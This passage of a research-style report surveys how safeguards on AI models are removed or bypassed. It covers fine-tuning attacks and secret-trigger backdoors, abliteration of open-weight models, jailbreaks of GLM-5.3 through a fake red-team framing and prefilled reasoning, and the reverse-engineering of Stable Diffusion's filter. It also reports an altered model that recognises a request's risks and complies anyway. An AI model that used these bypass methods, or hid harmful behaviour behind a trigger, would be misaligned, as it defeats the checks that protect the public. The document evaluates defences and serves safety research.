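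The single-direction account of refusal now looks too simple. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, studied 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as harm, missing information or a task the model can't do. Each set had its own direction, and a typical pair of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. But strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

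With the direction for safety refusals removed, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. This offers little reassurance about misuse, since the refusals that disappeared were the ones meant to prevent harm.

Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence that a model can still register a request as harmful while a jailbreak stops it from refusing. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the model's internal signal of harm gets clearer as a harmful answer goes on, and a developer can use it to bring the refusal back partway through. A hosted service could run such a check, but a user who downloads the model could presumably switch it off.

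These findings help explain why a model keeps its abilities when it loses its refusals. Its knowledge of chemistry or programming comes from an enormous amount of training and is spread through the weights, while refusal is a small addition that controls whether the model uses that knowledge. The two explanations may describe the same thing, since Arditi and colleagues found their directions in activations between the end of a request and the start of the answer, so the direction could determine the opening words.

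### What hosted services check

A company that offers fine-tuning can screen the customer's data before training, test the finished model, and filter its answers once it is in use. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the first two checks for several GPT-4 models. Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. The four categories don't obviously cover fraud or malicious software.

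OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for testing the finished model, including one for advice on illegal acts. Each has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails.

OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that hadn't used it before. According to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft said that from April 2026 it would be the only company to offer fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

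The checks also have false positives. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe, although its public moderation model had flagged nothing in it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer says a model trained twice on the same data passed the safety tests only the first time. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. Two complaints are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

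False negatives are a bigger worry than false positives. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful requests that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used for fine-tuning in 2023. A GPT-4 grader flagged all 100 examples, so a better screen can catch openly harmful data. But neither flagged any of the ten obedience examples, which weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards almost as much. A company also can't sensibly ban datasets like Alpaca, because fine-tuning is meant for such data.

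Testing the finished model should catch these cases, unless the attacker has planned for the test. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful answers only when a request contained a secret phrase. It did so for 63.3% of requests with the phrase and 4.2% of requests without it, not far above the original model's 1.8%. A tester who doesn't know the phrase will probably pass the model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes how an attacker can combine innocent-looking data with a model that behaves well until the trigger appears.

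A provider can also change the training itself. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals into the 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Qi, Panda and colleagues had more success by limiting how much fine-tuning could alter the first few tokens of an answer. With this limit, 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. For a model with a secret trigger, the limit reduced the rate with the trigger from 90.9% to 10.9%. The limit had little effect on fine-tuning for honest purposes, with the model scoring 50.1 on a summarising task, compared with 51.7 without the limit.

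These results are encouraging for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider runs the training and can still screen the answers with a classifier. But someone who downloads the weights chooses their own training method and can leave out the limit.

### Training against simulated attacks

Developers of open-weight models have to build protection into the weights before release. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing those weights. A well-known way to increase it is to simulate the attack during training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model to be harmful, measures how harmful it has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well.

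In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

average over a in A of H(a(θ)) + λ × U(θ).

Here A is a collection of simulated attacks, and a(θ) is the model's weights after attack a. H measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and U measures how much useful behaviour the unattacked model has lost. λ sets how much usefulness counts relative to resistance. Without U, the developer could get a perfect score by damaging the model until it couldn't write coherent sentences, including harmful ones.

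Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe this as the objective of Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They also describe an alternative method, SEAM, which tries to arrange the weights so that each fine-tuning step towards harmful answers also moves the model away from useful ones, leaving the attacker with a worse model.

TAR's weakness is that its formula averages only over the attacks in A, so the training does not optimize for resistance to any others. The developer also has to keep the simulated attacks short, because every update to the model involves running at least one of them. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models, each simulated attack lasted between 4 and 16 steps. A real attacker can train for thousands of steps, use different data, and try many settings until something works.

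Developers of these defences have nonetheless reported resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. A review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps. People who test their own defence may stop looking for attacks too early, and until recently each team chose its own attacks and measures.

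### A common test for defences

TamperBench, published in February 2026 by researchers from FAR.AI, the University of Waterloo and elsewhere, tests models and defences against the same attacks. The main test covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama 3 model with published defences built in.

Two of the nine attacks trained the model on harmless data, to imitate accidental damage. Three used harmful data, in one case in several languages. Another three combined harmful data with a jailbreak, and the last altered the model's internal representations without any training. For each pairing of model and attack, software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

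Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. They also tested each model's general knowledge and reasoning, and discarded any result where the model lost more than 10% of its original score. The limit matters because careless fine-tuning can leave a model that complies with every request but gives no useful help. With no limit, the most harmful setting for one Qwen model was one that cut its ability score from 59% to 18%.

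All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 for harmfulness under its strongest attack while keeping at least 90% of its ability. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The strongest attacks usually combined harmful data with a jailbreak, but plain fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.84.

The team also built seven defences into three models, giving 21 defended versions, and attacked those. None resisted the full set of attacks without damaging the model, but some did better than others:

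- **TAR** did best, though not by much. It cut average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on the other two.
- **Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD** left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two chat models.
- **CTRL and T-Vaccine** did worst overall. They cut the Llama models' ability scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, and average harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

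Even TAR's small success may partly reflect a loss of ability. In the version its developers published, the worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than for the undefended model, but the ability score was about 0.18 instead of 0.45. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A model that gets more questions wrong will also tend to write less convincing harmful answers, so a lower harmfulness score doesn't necessarily mean that the safeguard held.

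The defences looked better against a weaker attack, which trained the model briefly on data that was only 2% harmful. After the team tuned Booster for this attack, it lowered one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. The weaker attack is closer to what a hosted service faces after screening a customer's data, so these defences may be more useful there than on open-weight models. Against the full-strength attack, models with the tuned defences still scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness.

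The exact scores are probably a little high, since the best of 40 tries will include some luck, and the grader didn't check whether harmful answers were correct. But luck can't explain a result this uniform. The main test covered only small models, but the few larger ones the team tried were no safer. A simpler attack raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

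In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues showed that models defended with TAR or SEAM can still give harmful answers under simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning. They proposed adding one of those attacks to the defensive training, which cut the success of such attacks by 10% to 20%.

### Keeping the knowledge out

With all these defences, the model still contains the information the attacker wants. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning it at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed texts related to biological threats.

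The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a list of suspicious words. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. As in Anthropic's classifier cascade, running the simpler check first saved computation, and the filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list, about 8% of the main training data.

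The team measured what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. The questions are harmless, but someone who could answer them would probably also know related things that are dangerous. The filtered models did badly on these questions but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated ones.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with other defences withstood.

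This is much better evidence of tamper resistance than a developer's claim about refusals, but 10,000 steps of fine-tuning takes little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the whole attack would need about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which one modern data-centre chip could do in less than a day. The attacker's harder task is to find hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text, so the filter helps most when such text is scarce.

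The models were also small and had limited knowledge. The team trained the unfiltered one only until it answered about half of the four-option biology questions correctly, compared with a quarter for random guessing. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology texts left after filtering, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can still use information someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could answer questions about material in the prompt, which is where a search tool would also put it. An attacker who already has the right documents may want help understanding them.

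The team therefore combined filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful material disrupts its internal activity. The two defences complemented each other because circuit breaking gave some protection when the information was in the prompt. But no defence or combination they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

### How hard each safeguard is to reverse

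A developer can train a model to withhold certain information, try to remove that information from the trained model, or keep the model from learning it. The second approach is called unlearning, and circuit breaking is one way to attempt it.

| Approach | What happens to the knowledge | Effort needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding (refusal training) | It stays in the model | Six training steps for Llama 2, or an edit with no training |
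| Unlearning | The model can't easily use it, but much of it remains | Usually a few dozen to several hundred steps |
| Never learning (filtered data) | Most of it was never there | More than 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, unless the attacker supplies the knowledge in the prompt |

The step counts come from different models and tests, so the ratios between them mean little. For refusal training, "reversed" means that the model complies with harmful requests, while for filtering it means that the model can answer specialist questions. The order is still plausible because the safeguards differ in how much an attacker has to restore. Removing a refusal gives the attacker everything the model learned in its original training. Unlearning often just hides knowledge more deeply, and a little training on a related subject can bring it back. Filtering keeps the knowledge out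 of the training data, so the attacker has to teach it to the model.

Filtering also has drawbacks that the other approaches avoid. The developer has to choose the subjects before training begins, and can't add one later without training again. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Unrelated abilities didn't suffer, but a model that knows little virology will presumably be less useful to virologists. They filtered for one subject, and filtering would be harder for cyberattacks, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge.

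Filtering is not a sensible safeguard against many harms. Harassing someone or writing a fraudulent email, for example, takes general writing skill, which no developer would remove. For these harms, an open-weight developer has to rely on refusals and should assume that some users will remove the refusals.

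## Modified copies of open-weight language models in circulation

Like researchers, many hobbyists and businesses remove refusals from open-weight models by fine-tuning them or editing their weights ("abliteration"). Some publish the modified models for others to download.

As with any downloaded model, the original developer can't patch or recall a modified copy, see what people ask it, or ban its users. The UK's AI Security Institute writes that developers lose these options permanently once they release the weights.

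The same permanence has advantages. AISI points out that people who build on an open-weight model know its provider can't change or withdraw it, and that some safety research needs access to the weights.

### Counting the copies

Counts of altered models usually come from Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing open models. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR report published by WXXI News, gives the number of abliterated models listed there. The Financial Times got separate figures from the creator of one popular alteration tool for an article that The Irish Times also ran as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

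| What the figure covers | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated models on Hugging Face | About 600 | 2024 | WXXI News |
| Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | WXXI News |
| Models altered with one tool since its release in 2025 | Over 3,500 | 2026 | The tool's author, in The Irish Times |
| Downloads of those models | 13 million | 2026 | The tool's author, in The Irish Times |

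The number of listings for modified models on Hugging Face grew tenfold. If the earlier count is from the end of 2024, the number doubled about every five months. One likely reason is that altering a model has become much easier. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work used to require a senior data scientist but now requires only internet access and a $400 laptop.

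Abliterated models are still a tiny part of Hugging Face. A security researcher looking for malware there in late 2026 scanned more than three million repositories, according to the Japanese edition of HeadTopics. Six thousand abliterated models would be about 0.2% of that total.

A count of listings misses models that people keep private, share elsewhere or publish without an obvious label. A count of abliterated models also leaves out those that lost their refusals through fine-tuning. This second gap may be smaller, since NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models outnumber those altered by other methods on Hugging Face.

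The same count can also include one model many times. If someone publishes an altered model, and three other people each compress it to two smaller sizes for cheaper computers, the site has seven listings from a single alteration. We can't add the tool's 3,500 models to the 6,000 on Hugging Face, because the two groups probably overlap.

Thirteen million downloads is about 3,700 per model, though a few popular models probably account for most of them. The number of users could be much lower, since one person may download the same model several times and automated systems download models too. It could also be much higher, since a single copy run as an online service can serve thousands of people. The download figure comes from the tool's author, who has an interest in showing that the tool is popular. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) gives figures of a similar order, with thousands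 of altered models and millions of downloads. Orr co-founded Alice, which sells protection against such risks.

These numbers don't measure how capable the models are. A thousand altered copies of a weak model may be less useful to an attacker than one copy of a strong model.

### What altered models will answer

The Financial Times and Alice tested some altered models with harmful requests. A version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing poisonous gas in a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The newspaper also removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison.

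These tests are good evidence that models are easy to alter and that altered models comply, but weaker evidence of danger. The answer about lethal doses, for example, gives an attacker almost nothing new, because toxicology references list them. The Irish Times doesn't report whether anyone checked the answers for accuracy or compared them with what a web search would find. But some output, such as a story that sexualises children, is harmful even if the user could have produced it another way.

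Compliance rates also don't measure the model's tone. Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, worries less about the information than about the encouragement. Some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, and Hunter fears the effect on someone who has no other social contact. An ordinary search engine doesn't praise its users, so it is harder to dismiss altered models on the grounds that their answers are available elsewhere. However, the worry is based on demonstrations, not on a study of users.

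Filtering a model's training data limits what an altered copy can reveal, and OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models. Kawin Ethayarajh, who researches AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that this could leave a model "naive" and unable to tell when someone is using it for harm. That is a drawback for a model that is still supposed to refuse, but it matters less for an abliterated copy, which will usually help even if it recognises the harm.

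### A strong model with weak safeguards

The most detailed tests of an altered model come from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released in August 2026. Z.ai had warned that the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

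Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and speculates that closed-model companies are losing customers to cheaper open models. It therefore matters which of Anthropic's findings have outside support.

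Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided in April not to release to the public. In a test on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Another test used 100 randomly selected tasks in which the model had to take control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on four and Mythos Preview on six. These are small numbers, but GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed every task, so GLM-5.3's four successes are unlikely to be luck.

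The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached a similar conclusion twelve days before Anthropic published. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then. CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models, some of which were available only to vetted users.

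This roughly shows what the company gained by withholding Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but within five months anyone with enough computing power could run a model that did about as well on the Chrome test.

Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside GLM-5.3. In one session, the model worked for about a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit in eight hours using public information about two known flaws. This took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Anthropic chose to describe these two successes, so they don't show how often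 such attempts succeed.

### Before and after alteration

GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request for a cyberattack. Fasano and colleagues then tried three ways around the refusal:

- **A false professional framing**, which presented the attack as an authorised red-team exercise, got the model to engage 64% of the time.
- **Writing the start of the model's private reasoning for it** raised this to 92%, probably because refusal training mostly affects how a response begins.
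- **Abliteration** raised it to 100%.

The Japanese trade site ITmedia cautions that each figure applies only to the conditions it was measured under, and that the last figure doesn't mean every safeguard fails every time. In broader tests, abliteration left a few refusals in place. On two public sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%. On a third set, the altered model still refused 12% of requests. Tom's Hardware reports a single refusal rate of 6%, which matches the average of the three sets, and 14% for an altered GLM-5.3-Flash.

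The alteration did little damage to the model's abilities. ITmedia reports that the two versions did equally well on science tests and that the altered one lost only a few percent on some cybersecurity tests. The altered copy, which rarely refuses requests, therefore probably keeps most of the skill that Anthropic measured in the original. In one published example, it identified the risks of a request and complied anyway.

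None of the three methods worked on Claude, but the comparison with GLM-5.3 overstates Anthropic's advantage. Claude resists abliteration because Anthropic doesn't release its weights, so nobody outside the company can edit them. If the weights leaked, abliteration would probably remove Claude's refusals too. The comparison on the other two methods is more informative, although classifiers on Anthropic's servers may have helped protect the "safeguarded" Claude models, while GLM-5.3 had only its own training.

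Several outside developers published their own altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, which shows that the alteration is practical. However, no outside group has confirmed Anthropic's exact refusal rates.

### The cost of running a strong model

Tom's Hardware argues that Anthropic exaggerates the danger because few attackers could afford to use an altered GLM-5.3. The weights alone take up 306 gigabytes of specialised memory. Running the model at a useful speed takes about eight data-centre chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. Generating 100 million tokens on the rented chips would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. On top of that comes the alteration, which took Anthropic some 2,200 hours of chip time, or about $4,400. (Tom's Hardware says this was the cost for the smaller Flash version.)

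This is a real obstacle for a teenager with a laptop, but a single attack would cost much less than the estimate. The browser exploit took GLM-5.3 about a day, which would cost about $730 at the same rental price, assuming the rented chips work as fast as the ones behind Anthropic's test. An attacker who downloads a version that someone else has altered also doesn't have to pay to alter the model. Failed attempts would raise the total, and on the Chrome test GLM-5.3 failed about seven times for every success. Even so, a criminal group could probably afford it.

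Skill may be harder to get than money. Anthropic's sessions needed little human attention, but the people involved were security researchers who knew which software to examine and could tell whether an exploit worked. A novice might spend the same amount and get nothing usable.

For now, the altered models that run on an ordinary computer are private and nearly free but less capable, while the strongest need expensive hardware. Users avoid this compromise if someone else runs a strong altered model and lets customers send requests to it.

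### Altered models as a hosted service

In 2026 at least one company began openly offering altered versions of open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, through a web page or an API, according to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report. Customers don't need their own hardware to run the models and don't have to alter them themselves.

The company says its purpose is defensive. Security teams need to imitate attackers, and ordinary models refuse much of that work, so the company offers its models for offensive security work, red teaming and tests of AI agents. A co-founder says it wants defenders to "move as fast as possible".

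Safeguards like Fable 5's block defenders as well as attackers, which creates demand for altered models. Some security firms told TechCrunch that these models were valuable for advanced red teaming. Others preferred to fine-tune existing models for the task, which suggests that a defender doesn't always need a model that will help with everything.

Critics expect attackers to use the service too. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to cause harm. The company offers a moderation layer, but customers set the rules. A business can use the layer to keep its own users from misusing a product built on the model, but the layer won't stop a customer who is the attacker. The company says it is working on preventing violence, but it hadn't introduced robust identity checks when SC Media reported on it.

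A hosted service, unlike someone who shares a file, could restore most of the missing controls because requests pass through its servers. It could offer vetted defenders a model that rarely refuses and turn other people away, much as Anthropic does with the Mythos models. A service that does none of this gives attackers the convenience of a commercial product without the usual checks.

### What hosting platforms forbid

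Hugging Face enforces its content rules unevenly. Its policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent", yet Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found image tools on the site made to produce such content. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found "virtually no safeguards" against uploading such tools to the part of the site where people run models online, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

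Rules are harder to write for altered language models than for tools with an obvious forbidden use, such as producing fake nudes of a named politician. An abliterated language model can help write a scam or test a company's defences against scams, and its maker may have intended neither. According to NPR, the *International AI Safety Report* says platforms can limit access to models specifically trained for "harmful purposes". Many abliterated models would fall outside such a rule, because their makers removed a behaviour rather than training the model for anything harmful. Hugging Face displays over 6,000 of them, so it evidently doesn't treat the removal of refusals as a reason to take a model down.

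The code-sharing site GitHub, which hosts the tool that the Financial Times used, makes a similar distinction. It bans content that directly supports active attacks or malware campaigns, but allows code that someone could use to develop malware or exploits, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. The rule is reasonable for traditional security tools, which defenders often use to test their own systems. Whether it suits a tool that removes refusals depends on how many defenders need one, which nobody has measured.

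Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a known technical challenge for all open models and that it evaluates its own models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it doesn't release models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk.

In NPR's report, the tool's author rejects the idea that companies should decide what people may ask. The author compares AI models to search engines and argues that a small group of companies sets the limits for everyone else. If only the powerful can use unrestricted models, the author says, they will keep their power forever. This is a fair objection to refusals on politics or taste, but it is much less convincing for mass-casualty weapons, where the case for a limit doesn't depend on one company's preferences.

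Removing abliterated models from one platform would have a limited effect. Existing copies would remain on people's computers, and the tool's author is already working to keep it available if platforms take the models down. Removal might still make the models harder for casual users to find, which could prevent some impulsive misuse.

### Misuse on record

Nobody knows how much harm altered models have caused, partly because people can run them without an internet connection. Most public evidence about individual users is anecdotal. NPR mentions several X accounts whose owners said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, which isn't necessarily illegal or harmful. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls was pointed to a tool for altering models. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack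 on a building.

The last two cases show that people with harmful aims know about these models. NPR doesn't link either case to a completed crime, and a boast in a chat room may be false. Crimes could still have happened without evidence that a model was involved, because the victim of a fraudulent email sees only the email and not the private model used to write it.

Researchers have better evidence about criminal services that resell access to language models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a study of 212 real-world cases that found eight language models behind malicious services. The services wrote phishing emails, built phishing websites and generated code to exploit software flaws. Some of the services relied on uncensored models, which are often altered versions of legitimate ones. So criminals were selling access to altered models before GLM-5.3 appeared. It is less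 clear how much crime this added, because a fraudster can also jailbreak an ordinary model or write a phishing email by hand.

Altered models can also harm the people who download them. Düzgün, the researcher who scanned Hugging Face, found malware in five models advertised as uncensored. One account uploaded two of them in mid-November 2026. Both contained malware from the start, but it could not run until the account published an update on 26 November. After that, loading the updated model in an ordinary AI program could start the malware.

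The malware sent the attacker passwords saved in the victim's browser and used idle computers to mine cryptocurrency. It could also record keystrokes, take screenshots and use the webcam. HeadTopics doesn't give the number of victims. One of the two models had "abliterated" in its name, so a count by label would have included it.

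## Image and video generators

A fake sexual picture of a real person is harmful in itself, even if the user could have made it with another tool, whereas a language model's answer usually harms nobody until someone acts on it.

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts with random noise and cleans it up in steps, guided by the user's written description (the prompt). Developers can add protection in five places:

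1. A prompt filter reads the description and blocks forbidden requests.
2. Filtering the training data removes sexual or violent pictures before the model can learn from them.
3. Changes to the model steer it away from a concept such as nudity, either by altering the weights or by guiding each step of the cleaning. Researchers call the first approach concept erasure.
4. An output classifier examines the finished picture before the user sees it.
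5. A watermark or hidden label marks the picture as AI-made. This prevents nothing by itself, but it can help other people recognise the picture later.

As with language models, anyone who downloads the generator can leave out the prompt filter and output classifier.

### Harmless words, prohibited pictures

Attackers reword prompts for image generators much as they do for language models. *SteerDiff* (2024), which proposes a defence, describes attackers who paraphrase a request or replace the telltale words. In its tests on nudity, about 25% of attacks succeeded even against the best defence.

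Even a harmless prompt can produce a prohibited picture. *ART* (2024) presents a method for finding harmless prompts that lead to unsafe pictures. A prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified, and the generator fills in the clothing, pose and background from patterns in its training data. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites research in which generators sexualised women more often than men.

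A prompt filter can work perfectly and still let a prohibited picture through, so the output classifier matters more for images than for text. It is also harder to evade by disguising the output. A user can ask a language model to answer in code words, but a picture disguised enough to fool the classifier may no longer be recognisable to the person who wanted it.

The output classifier may detect nudity, but the image alone doesn't show whether the person in it consented to it. To judge consent, the provider needs the prompt, any photograph the user uploaded, and rules about depicting real people.

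### Stable Diffusion's optional filter

Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, was the first major open-weight image generator with a safety filter in separate code. Nobody had documented what the filter did, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked it out in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a matching caption get similar lists. It compares each finished picture with 17 stored concepts and blacks the picture out if, for any concept i,

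(x · c_i) / (|x| |c_i|) > t_i.

Here x is the picture's list of numbers, c_i is the concept's list, and t_i is the threshold for that concept. The left side measures similarity, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The filter is stricter when a picture also resembles one of three "special care" concepts, all descriptions of children. For example, a picture that scores 0.22 against a threshold of 0.25 normally passes, but a special care match might lower the threshold to 0.20, and the filter would then block the picture.

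The developers published the concepts only as numbers, to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found close matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual. The filter ignored violence and gore, and its extra strictness about children only lowered the thresholds for sexual concepts. The generator also put no limits on realistic pictures of real people.

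The filter also blocked images it should have allowed. It blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the team substituted Joe Biden or "a woman". This was one prompt and a small sample, but it shows how a filter based on similarity can pick up an irrelevant association.

Stability AI first gave the model to researchers without the filter, then added the filter three days before the public release. Rando and colleagues argue that filtering the training data would probably prevent far more misuse than any output filter. They also recommend prompt filters, public documentation and a contact for reporting flaws. Documentation would mainly help businesses that want to keep their own products free of harmful images, but it can't protect anyone from a user who runs the model at home without the filter.

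### Models made to imitate real people

People who alter an image generator often want to add something, such as a particular person's face, whereas those who alter a language model usually want to remove its refusals. They commonly add the face with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA needs few photographs and runs on a good home computer.

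This limits how well filtering training data works as a safeguard, because a user can supply the data the developer left out, as with the language models trained without biology texts.

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted the models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Nearly all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when an open-weight generator called Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

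Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two groups.

The team also hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular Flux and Stable Diffusion variants on two sites. They found 2,081 that imitated real people, 96% of them women.

| Variants made to imitate real people | Hugging Face | Civitai |
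|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The gap between the sites is probably smaller than it looks, because the Civitai sample included only LoRA models, the type people mostly use for this purpose.

For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures, so they don't know how many models would produce sexual ones. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had the tag "nude". Civitai's rules prohibited sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit labels. But the rules applied to pictures displayed on the site and didn't clearly forbid models that could make such pictures. The counts have the same limits as those for altered language models and don't show how many pictures people made.

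Enforcement seemed to work where the site took it seriously. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and the researchers found no models designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. Banning individual uploaders could also help, since one user had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models.

### Child abuse images in circulation

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online, found 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

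The number of AI-generated child sexual abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Jacques (2026) reports in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* that 65% of the AI videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos.

The trend is less steady than these figures suggest. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 images and videos in 2025, up 14% from 2024. That implies about 7,000 still images in 2024, so stills fell by roughly a third in 2025 before climbing again. The IWF counts what its analysts find and assess, so its totals don't measure how much people produce.

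The figures also don't show which generators people used, but altered models are part of the problem. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes models optimised for this material, whose output often contains the likeness of real children.

### Grok, a failure on a hosted service

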